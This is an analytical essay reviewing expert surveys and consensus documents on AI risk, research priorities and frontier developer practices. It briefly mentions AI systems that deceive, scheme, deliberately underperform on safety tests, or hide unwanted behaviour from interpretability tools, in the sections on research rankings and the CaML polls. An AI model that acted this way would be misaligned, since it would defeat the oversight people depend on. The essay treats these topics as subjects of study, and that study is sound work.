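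Saeri and colleagues emphasise that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. They didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes will happen, and we can't work that out from the separate figures. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance would be at least 85%. If they were mostly different labels for the same few disasters, it could be close to 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk.

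The figures may also be too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert rated only their own specialities. Even with pragmatic steps, none of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, fell below 5%. The format probably contributed, since someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in each.

All the experts could choose up to three top concerns from the full list, and their choices varied widely. The most common was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%, so the most popular choice had only about twice the support expected by chance.

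### Disagreement in the tails

The experts mostly agreed that the typical harm from these risks would be "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, the most severe level on the scale. For example, one expert might put 80% on substantial harm and 10% on each neighbouring level, while another puts 20% on each of the five levels. Both would have a mean severity of 3, but the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 20% chance.

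The panel's headline probabilities are means, so they don't show this disagreement. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no historical record to anchor estimates, such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. For cybercrime, experts can start from a record of past losses.

The comments on misalignment help explain the gap. One expert expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 40–80 hours, and thought that without new precautions a misaligned system could well go undetected and cause a catastrophe. Another expected many narrow systems with badly chosen goals, each doing limited damage. A third doubted that AI systems could form their own goals yet. Part of this dispute, unlike most disputes about existential risk, should be settled within five years, because people can check what AI systems can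 do in 2030.

### Who is vulnerable, and who is responsible?

The experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk and how responsible each group was for dealing with it. They saw AI users and the wider public as the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and enough matched it exactly. The threshold for exact matches is more than 60% of answers in the study's main text but more than 50% in the supplement, so a rating could meet the supplement's definition and not the main text's. Saeri and colleagues didn't apply the rule to severity because each expert answered that question with a spread of probabilities.

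Consensus was much more common at the extremes. Experts reached it on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The one-point rule can't explain this, because it makes consensus easier around a middle rating, where it allows three of the five possible answers, than at the top, where it allows only two. But the scale may contribute, since experts who would have gone higher than "extremely vulnerable" all have to give that same rating.

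Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle settle it, and the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, since it depends on values. This distinction is useful, but the study's questions don't follow it cleanly, because they define responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and only obligation is plainly a matter of values. One expert argued that cloud providers deserve a high rating for responsibility because small developers often switch on the provider's bias detection and trust it to work, which a survey of developers could test. Another thought users should bear more of the blame than developers, as with crimes committed with knives, which is a value judgment that a survey couldn't settle. Measuring how much of the disagreement is about values would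 require asking about the three parts separately.

### Can the two studies be compared?

Clarke and colleagues surveyed people who had chosen to work on the long-term dangers of AI. The 2026 panel was much more varied and included specialists in discrimination, privacy and energy use. Forty-six per cent of its members claimed expertise in AI systems pursuing their own goals, and only nine people said they worked at a company building the most advanced AI. The panel's results are better read as the views of AI risk specialists in general than as those of alignment researchers.

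The questions differ even more than the respondents. The 2026 study counts disasters far short of an existential catastrophe, but only if they happen within five years. A researcher who expects AI systems to seize control in 2040 could give takeover 90% in the 2020 survey and a catastrophe from misalignment close to 0% in the 2026 one without changing her mind. So the lower ranking of misalignment in 2026 is not evidence that alignment researchers now worry about it less.

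Neither study measured how much anyone could do about each danger. Clarke and colleagues deliberately left out interventions, and the 2026 experts rated an unspecified package of pragmatic steps without saying which would work. Someone who thinks war is the most likely catastrophe might still spend her career on misalignment because she doubts that one more researcher would affect whether countries fight.

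## Do they agree on research priorities, and do they know what their colleagues think?

The February 2026 summit survey covered priorities as well as risk. Attendees said whether people working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several dangers and fields. They answered on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more").

Attendees most wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power permanently. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more, and the mean was +0.78. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future go well in addition to averting disaster, also had clear support, with a mean of +0.51. The mean for takeover by misaligned AI, the danger most central to alignment research, was −0.14, a slight preference for less work.

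That average combines two groups who disagree. Attendees who thought AGI at least 50% likely by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, and those with later timelines leaned substantially towards less. Timelines were only weakly related to attendees' estimates of the risk, so they seem to matter more for research priorities. One possible explanation, which the organisers didn't test, is that someone who expects AGI in 2030 doubts that existing research will be ready in time, while someone who expects it in 2040 thinks today's teams can manage.

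The word "margin" was also ambiguous. A reader of the results guessed that some attendees had imagined a growing budget and others a fixed one. Suppose two attendees both want a larger share of the field's effort to go to work on human takeover. The one who imagines a growing budget can answer "more" for every danger. The one who imagines a fixed budget has to cut something, and may cut work on misaligned takeover because so many people already do it. The two could then give opposite answers about misaligned takeover despite wanting the same mix of work.

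The same reader pointed out that the organisers' reading list had included memos calling for more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, though he didn't have full data on this.

Fifty-eight attendees also chose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had picked three at random, about 21% would have chosen each sub-field. Attendees may still consider technical research vital but think it has enough money, since they broadly agreed in their memos for the summit that the field is short of talented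 people rather than funding.

### Which technical research looks most promising?

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked technical researchers more detailed questions in *Expert Survey*, which covered 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. The areas ranged from interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) to the physical security of data centres. They invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written important papers in these areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent picked the categories that matched their expertise and rated the areas within them.

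For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or an economic impact above $10 billion. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two mean ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either statement, including everything on fairness, privacy and ethics. Below are the top five of the remaining 76 areas, the bottom three, and two from the middle that divided respondents.

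| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
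| 5 | Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 45 | Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 12 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |
| 74 | Double descent and overparameterization | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Implicit bias of optimization algorithms | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Optimization and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

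Most of the top areas are ways to find out what AI systems can do or to monitor what they are doing. The bottom three belong to the theory of why machine learning works. Their raters had chosen that category as one they knew well, so the low scores don't just reflect outsiders' prejudice. But the questions put basic theory at a disadvantage, because it rarely prevents a specific disaster within two years.

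The $10 million budget also lowered the ranking of security work. Access control, which protects the ways people and programs reach a model, scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. Respondents might have ranked it near the top if the survey had asked about spending $1 billion over ten years.

The exact ranks mean little because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5, the area would have dropped to sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so one area may have scored higher than another only because its raters were more generous.

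The spread of the ratings is more informative for areas with more raters. Sixteen people rated methods for detecting hidden abilities, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a safety test, and the variance of their ratings averaged only 0.29 across the two statements. The most disputed area was verifiable architectures, which means designing AI systems so that engineers can prove they are safe. Its 12 raters' average variance was 2.80. Ratings spread evenly across the scale would have given about 2.2, so they must have bunched towards the ends. The mean and variance for importance imply that seven or eight of the 12 gave it a 5 and three or four gave it a 1 or 2, so its middling rank reflects few raters' opinions.

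Interpretability researchers seem to agree about some of their work but not the rest. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable ranked 13th and was one of the five areas O'Brien and colleagues list as having the strongest agreement. Feature and circuit analysis, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular components, had the second-highest variance of any area. Respondents may have agreed that someone should test the methods because they disagreed about how well the methods work.

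### The CaML polls

A similar disagreement about interpretability came up in polls run between June and September 2026 by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. CaML began with seven statements, such as "Alignment to specific values is underrated in research relative to control". It said that people it had talked to had wildly different ideas of how opinion in the field was divided.

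In the next round, CaML privately asked a panel of 14 researchers to rate 14 statements on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then put the same statements, plus a fifteenth, to a public vote on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Members of the public used the same scale and cast 1,444 votes, a little under 100 per statement.

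In the open poll, 89% agreed that alignment should promote compassion alongside traits such as honesty, the highest agreement on any statement. The panel wasn't asked about this. The second-highest agreement, 84%, was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was much less sure, with a mean of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought an AI could do this only if developers put strong training pressure on it or gave it extensive control over training, such as that of its successor. Another expected a long contest in which each side keeps adapting to the other.

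Both groups doubted that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is on track. Only three of the 73 people who voted on this in the open poll thought it was. The two groups differed most on whether s-risk work is more important at the margin than work on existential risk (the mean was +1.2 for the panel and −1.2 for the open poll). Panellists also disagreed with one another most about this, with a standard deviation of 3.2.

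The panel was not representative of alignment researchers, so that gap should not be read as one between alignment experts and everyone else. Howie Lempel, a reader of the results, counted about seven panellists who mainly worked on or wrote about animals, digital minds or suffering. He doubted that anyone would say the same of close to half of core alignment researchers. CaML had mentioned the problem only in a list of caveats at the end. It accepted the criticism and added a line near the start saying that most of the panel focus on s-risks.

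Respondents to the open poll disagreed most about the statement "Non-human suffering is neglected by the AI safety community", with a standard deviation of 3.1. CaML suspected that people who agreed were comparing the attention the community gives animals and digital minds with the amount of suffering at stake, while people who disagreed were comparing it with the even lower attention the general public gives them. Both could be right, so part of the split may come from how people interpreted the statement.

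### Were the statements too vague?

Another reader found many of the statements vague and said he didn't know how to answer them. One of his examples was "Benchmarks will become useless" (a benchmark is a standard test of an AI system). He wanted to know whether this meant 90%, 99% or 99.9% of benchmarks, whether it referred to today's or future ones, and how useless they had to be. His answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He suggested making the questions precise enough for the forecasting site Metaculus and said he would put very little weight on the results as they stood.

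CaML addressed some of this in notes beside the open poll. It defined "useless" to mean that a benchmark's results should no longer count as evidence about how models behave outside testing, and it told voters to think about roughly the next two years unless a statement specified another period. It didn't specify how many benchmarks had to fail. One of the organisers replied that he would think about how specific to make future questions, but warned that clarifications could make the polls less accessible. Someone else wrote that they had changed one answer a lot after learning what the statement was supposed to mean.

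CaML added the notes in response to the panel's feedback, so if the panellists had already answered by then, the two groups were responding to slightly different questions. Voters were also instructed to treat their level of agreement as a credence. That makes sense for a prediction about benchmarks, but a voter might choose +2 for "compassion should be one of those characteristics" because they like the idea moderately, not because they are 70% sure of it. A 0 could come from someone who had weighed the arguments carefully or from someone who had no idea.

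The critic was right that these averages can't serve as forecasts. The comments are more useful because they show which words people interpret differently, and CaML said its main aim was to start a discussion.

### How to measure what people think their colleagues think

CaML ran its polls partly because people had such different impressions of what others in the field believe. Prediction questions measure those impressions more directly, by asking people to guess how their colleagues will answer. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put such questions to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They took the idea from earlier surveys of philosophers.

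Their results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues within three years. Respondents first said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of researchers like them would agree, choosing from five bands (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). To get an average guess, Michael and colleagues treated each answer as the midpoint of its band.

| Statement (shortened) | Actually agreed | Average guess |
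|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

Mistakes like these can waste effort. A young researcher who wants to borrow methods from cognitive science may drop the idea because she thinks reviewers will dislike it, even though most of them share her interest.

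A large gap may mean that people don't know what their colleagues think, rather than that they hold a false belief about it. Someone with no idea will probably guess somewhere in the middle, and the average of many such guesses will be close to 50% whatever the truth is. That average will overstate support for unpopular views and understate it for popular ones, which is the pattern in the first three rows. Even the very large gap on scaling could come mostly from this kind of guessing.

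Statements that divided the field evenly give better evidence. About half of the respondents thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and about half thought the same of built-in assumptions designed by experts. The average guesses of these shares were 12 to 19 percentage points too low. Random guesses would have averaged close to half, so respondents must have shared an impression that these ideas were out of fashion. The row on explainable models shows a similar mistake.

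Respondents' confidence in their guesses did not predict their accuracy. The few who said they were completely confident had the largest average error of any group, at 20.9 percentage points, while those who said they were slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5 points.

### What alignment researchers got wrong about one another

In 2024 AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio is a for-profit company that pursues neglected approaches to alignment. It recruited respondents mainly through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements that began "I think" on a five-point scale, then rated versions of the same statements that began "I think the alignment community as a whole believes".

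Few respondents thought research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, or that current projects covered the plausible approaches well. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

The researchers surveyed predicted one another's research preferences accurately. They thought evaluations (tests of what models can do and how they behave) and interpretability were the most promising directions, followed by attempts to control AI systems directly, for example by removing deception. They were less keen on having AI systems solve alignment for us, and least keen on theory. The 2025 survey of technical researchers also put evaluations near the top and gave theory some of its lowest scores.

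Their predictions about other questions were much worse. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought the community did. They also thought the community saw advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research as mutually exclusive, when most respondents rejected that view. And they were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. A researcher can have this hope and still think the field is off track, since significant progress can fall short of a solution.

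The format makes the size of these errors hard to judge. Suppose that 60% of researchers support a pause and everybody knows it. All of them could correctly say that the community supports a pause, so the survey would show 100% predicting agreement and 60% agreeing, a 40-point gap even though nobody was wrong. The clearest errors are therefore the reversals, where most people held one view and expected the community to hold the opposite one, as with AGI within five years. AE Studio suggested that a future survey could let people predict the whole distribution of answers.

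Two respondents also complained that the survey's questions about capabilities were unclear. A reader who had quit the survey partway through suspected that most people who finished it were junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year.

AE Studio took the pessimism about current research as a reason to fund neglected approaches, including the kind it works on. That is a reasonable argument for trying more things, but doubts about popular approaches don't show that any particular alternative would do better. Respondents to its survey gave low ratings to theory, and AE Studio thinks its own approaches would probably fall into that category.

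These answers are now more than two years old, and later surveys have revisited some of the same subjects. Very short timelines were still a minority view at the February 2026 summit. In their memos, attendees disagreed about how well alignment is going. Some thought developers had substantially reduced the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable. CaML's 2026 polls asked people only for their own views, so they can't show whether alignment researchers have become any better at predicting their colleagues' views.

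## Do experts agree on what frontier AI developers should do?

People who disagree about the size of the risk can still want the same precautions. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and one who puts it at 50% might both want a company to check, before releasing a model, whether the model can help someone build a bioweapon. Surveys about what frontier developers (the companies building the most capable AI systems) should do have found much more agreement than surveys about P(doom). Some of that agreement depends on how general the questions are.

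The best-known of these surveys comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 responded in April and May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements, 20 of them optional, about what "AGI labs" should do. They used a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". "AGI labs" included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

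On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. All but one of the 51 respondents (98%) agreed with each of seven practices. Four of these were assessing a model's risks before release, testing it for dangerous capabilities, commissioning outside audits, and hiring external red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The other three were restricting how people can use a powerful model, monitoring how they use it, and reviewing research for potential harms before publishing it.

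The least popular statement, with a mean of +0.4, was that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. About 42% agreed, 13% disagreed, 29% were neutral and 16% didn't know, making it the only practice without majority support. The statement that labs should not deploy models much more capable than any that exist drew the most disagreement, at 16%, followed by letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release, at 15%.

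Respondents answered "I don't know" most often (25.5%) on enterprise risk management, which means managing risk systematically across a whole organisation. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents didn't recognise the term, and said they should have explained it better. The second-highest share, 22%, was for a statement that labs should warn the people a model will harm. Respondents may have had trouble imagining how a company would know whom to warn.

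### Did people at the companies answer differently?

Respondents from the labs gave higher ratings overall than those from academia or civil society, but the pattern varied from one practice to another.

| Mean rating (−2 to +2) | Labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 statements | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Let other labs' researchers examine models before release | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
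| Give independent researchers access to released models | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Notify governments before release | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people a model will harm | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify other labs before release | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

People at the labs seem more willing to have other researchers examine their models than to report to a government. They were also less supportive than everyone else of pausing development when a model shows dangerous capabilities (+1.4 against +1.9). None of the differences between groups on individual practices was statistically significant, but with 25 respondents from labs and 13 from each of the other two groups, only a very large difference would have reached significance.

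Schuett and colleagues reported a significant difference in overall agreement between the labs and each of the other groups, but their test apparently treated every rating as a separate observation. They give a test statistic of about 325,000 for labs against academia, while comparing 25 people with 13 could produce at most 325. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, and one enthusiastic respondent could contribute 50 high ones. The evidence for this difference is therefore weaker than the published result suggests.

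### The Unjournal's criticisms

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked two evaluators to assess the survey. Both rated it highly but had doubts about the respondents, the statements and what agreement with the statements meant (The Unjournal, 2025).

The main concern about the sample in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) was that it included too many safety-minded people. Schuett and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that their invitation list probably favoured experts they knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind and one at Schuett's own organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

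The consensus doesn't depend on the labs' employees, since academics and people in civil society also averaged more than +1. But Schuett and colleagues chose these respondents, like the lab employees, for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so they were unlikely to invite a computer scientist who considers AGI a distraction from more ordinary harms. The survey is therefore good evidence of agreement among specialists who already take AGI seriously, but much weaker evidence about AI experts in general.

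The second evaluator questioned how Schuett and colleagues chose the statements, which came from labs' current and planned practices, published proposals and conversations with experts. According to *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*, the evaluator wanted explicit criteria for including a practice and suspected that lab employees were partly endorsing what their employers already did. This could explain some of the labs' higher average, but not why lab employees were the strongest supporters of letting rival labs examine their models, which was not standard practice.

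The most serious criticism came from the first evaluator, who wrote that the statements mostly capture agreement in principle and asked whether respondents would still support red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The survey can't answer that, because none of its questions involved a trade-off.

*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, includes the full wording of the statements, and many of them are easy to accept. One is that labs should establish "appropriate" safety restrictions. Someone who wants to keep a model off the internet and someone who only wants it to refuse questions about weapons can both strongly agree with that. Another is that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which even someone who expects no model to be dangerous enough can accept.

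The statement against deploying models far more capable than existing ones has no such qualifier. It would forbid something that the companies compete to do, and it attracted the most disagreement. But cost doesn't fully explain the ratings, because respondents gave a mean of +1.4 to the statement that labs should eventually match the information security of intelligence agencies, which would be expensive. People also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them, and all 50 statements recommended a practice.

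Schuett and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledged that they had not asked respondents for their reasons, and thought that abstract wording had probably raised agreement. But they called the result "a feature, not a bug", because a list of broadly supported practices gives standard-setters something to develop in detail. That is a fair defence of the survey as a starting point, but a regulator would still need to know how long an audit should last, who should pay for it and what happens if a model fails.

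The second evaluator also objected to the survey's conclusion that labs needed to improve their risk management, because respondents had rated what labs should do, not what they were doing. That conclusion needs separate evidence of the labs' conduct. Schuett and colleagues had looked for some and found no public sign that the labs had board risk committees, chief risk officers or internal audit teams, though a company can have these without announcing it.

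### What happens when the questions are more specific?

A later survey covered thresholds, points set in advance beyond which a developer has to take extra precautions. A company might base one on what a model can do, how much harm it is likely to cause or how much computing power was used to train it. In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements on the same scale as in 2023 (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Most invitations went to a network of experts run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The network's members come from government, business, academia and civil society.

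Respondents could not consistently agree with every statement, because some contradicted each other. They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and leaned against letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (+1.56), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (+1.54).

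Respondents often agreed on a general principle but not on its details. They thought that thresholds should have a justification, but had no consensus on what kind. They generally agreed that a company should disclose when it has crossed a threshold, but not on what else it should do.

In the 2023 survey, for example, the statement that labs should pause when they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities had a mean of +1.6. In the thresholds survey, the statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses had the second-highest disagreement of the 98 statements, and 22% of respondents were neutral. The later statement would commit a company to a rule for when to pause, while the earlier one lets the company judge what is sufficiently dangerous. This fits the evaluator's suspicion that support weakens as commitments become more concrete, though the two surveys also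 asked different people.

The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should depend on the computing power used in training. Computing power is easy to measure and verify, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and developers can find ways to build a capable model with less of it. Respondents widely agreed that it shouldn't be the only test of whether a system is too risky, but they disagreed about whether it is useful as a first filter to pick out systems that need a closer look. Respondents in the private sector leaned slightly against using it this way (−0.17), while other respondents favoured it (+0.79).

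Private-sector respondents were also less keen on making companies notify an independent public body when they cross a capability threshold (+0.5 against +1.33). In 2023, lab employees were similarly reluctant to notify governments. That difference wasn't significant, but finding it again in another sample makes it more believable. The private-sector group in the second survey was also small, about a fifth of those who gave their sector, and it included people from companies that don't build frontier models.

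Schuett and colleagues point out that they didn't ask whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, which some respondents doubted in their comments. High ratings for how thresholds should work don't show that experts want thresholds, because someone who thinks they are useless could still agree that any threshold should be verifiable.

Two other studies asked how effective precautions would be, which is a different question from whether developers should take them. An expert might consider a measure effective but too costly, or doubt that it does much but support it because it is cheap. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about how effective they thought 27 measures would be. The Delphi panel run by Saeri and colleagues judged that the unspecified package of pragmatic steps would cut the number of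 risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from 18 to five.

### How far have companies and governments adopted these practices?

Many developers now publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of which include practices from the 2023 survey. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

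The 2023 respondents supported appointing a chief risk officer (mean +1.4), but the median company scored 0% on having an executive in charge of risk. Respondents also supported internal audit teams (mean +1.3), but seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. This wording left the decision open, much as the 2023 statement on pausing allowed.

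These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues took their standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop them, so low scores are partly to be expected. The lab employees who answered in 2023 may still have been sincere despite the gap, since a researcher at Google DeepMind, for example, can want a chief risk officer without having the power to appoint one.

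Governments have made some of this compulsory. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though it isn't yet clear what counts as a violation.

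The California frameworks have to cover models that a company uses only internally. In 2023, the statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones, including by assessing the risks first, ranked 45th out of 50. Its mean was still +1.0, so the law didn't go against the experts, but legislators have not simply followed the experts' ranking.

### Why a consensus document is not a survey

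Experts can also express agreement by negotiating a text together. Suppose 100 researchers meet to write recommendations. Ninety-five want better tests for dangerous capabilities and the other five don't mind. Sixty want a pause on training larger models and 40 strongly oppose one. The group will probably recommend better tests and drop the pause, or replace it with something everyone can accept, such as research on when a pause would be justified. A survey would have shown 95% support for better tests and 60% for a pause, but someone who reads only the finished document can't tell that the group was divided about a pause.

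The main example in AI safety is the *Singapore Consensus*, which sets out priorities for technical research. A committee of eight drafted the first version (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), drawing on the International AI Safety Report and earlier lists of research priorities. The committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists who have warned about the dangers of AI. It sent the draft to the more than 100 people from 11 countries who attended a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The draft then went through several rounds of changes in response to written and spoken comments.

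The organisers aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus" and avoided several likely disputes from the start. They left out policy research, so participants didn't have to agree on whether governments should restrict AI development. They also defined terms for the document without claiming that their definitions were better than anyone else's. Song and colleagues describe comments and revisions but no vote.

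Contributors included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, which is pessimistic about AI risk, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. All of them could support research on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, however large they thought that risk was. Someone who considers it negligible might welcome the research as a way to reassure others. Contributing to the same document therefore doesn't show that they assign similar probabilities to the risk.

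Negotiation also tends to make a list longer. If two researchers disagree about which of two topics matters more, a committee can satisfy them by including both. This works well for a document meant to get scientists and governments talking, but a funder who can afford only one topic learns little from it.

A second version (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed a conference in May 2026. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and a steering committee of 14, including all eight members of the 2025 committee. The most visible change was to make societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, a fourth main area of research instead of a subsection under the control of AI systems, as it was in 2025. The contributors explain that growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. That is a good reason for the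 change, but the document doesn't show whether nearly all the contributors wanted it or only a persuasive few.

The 2026 version also came closer to making recommendations for developers. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. Like the 2023 statements, these principles are easy to support in general, but it is difficult to decide how much access an agent needs when more access would make it more useful.

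The executive summary reports "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" but doesn't quantify it. The claim may well be true, but agreement among the contributors is partly a product of the process, because people who reject the whole approach are unlikely to attend, and those who attend have a chance to remove whatever they object to.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also doesn't show how many of its contributors agree with its conclusions. It names dozens of them, from companies, universities and other organisations, but the writing group takes responsibility for the conclusions and says that they don't represent the position of any individual, institution or country. The report's discussion of risk draws on "expert and institutional assessments", but it lists no expert survey of its own among its data sources.

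A negotiated text still has an advantage over a survey, because the people drafting it can keep revising a phrase until they can all accept it. The 2023 respondents didn't have to settle what "appropriate" restrictions were. Agreed wording is useful when companies or countries that distrust each other want to cooperate. The organisers could also have each contributor rate every proposal privately before the negotiation begins, and publish the spread of ratings beside the final text so that readers can see how much disagreement the shared wording hides.

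## How do safety researchers' views differ from those of other AI experts?

Most people in the surveys described so far work on AI safety or governance, or joined a study because it was about the dangers of AI. The main evidence about AI researchers in general comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals, whatever their subject.

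AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six major venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake.

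*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the previous round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of those they looked for. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives the response rate as 15% and explains that the invitation obscured the topic, which made it harder for people to choose to take part out of worry about AI.

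| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year when machines are 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year when machines are 50% likely to be able to do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |

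The risk is the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts also worded the question in other ways and got similar answers.

The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%. In 2023, between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded, according to an AI Impacts blog post. In 2024 the share was 51%, so the median answer was at least 10%. Researchers may have become somewhat more worried, but their estimates did not typically double.

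### How large is the gap in risk estimates?

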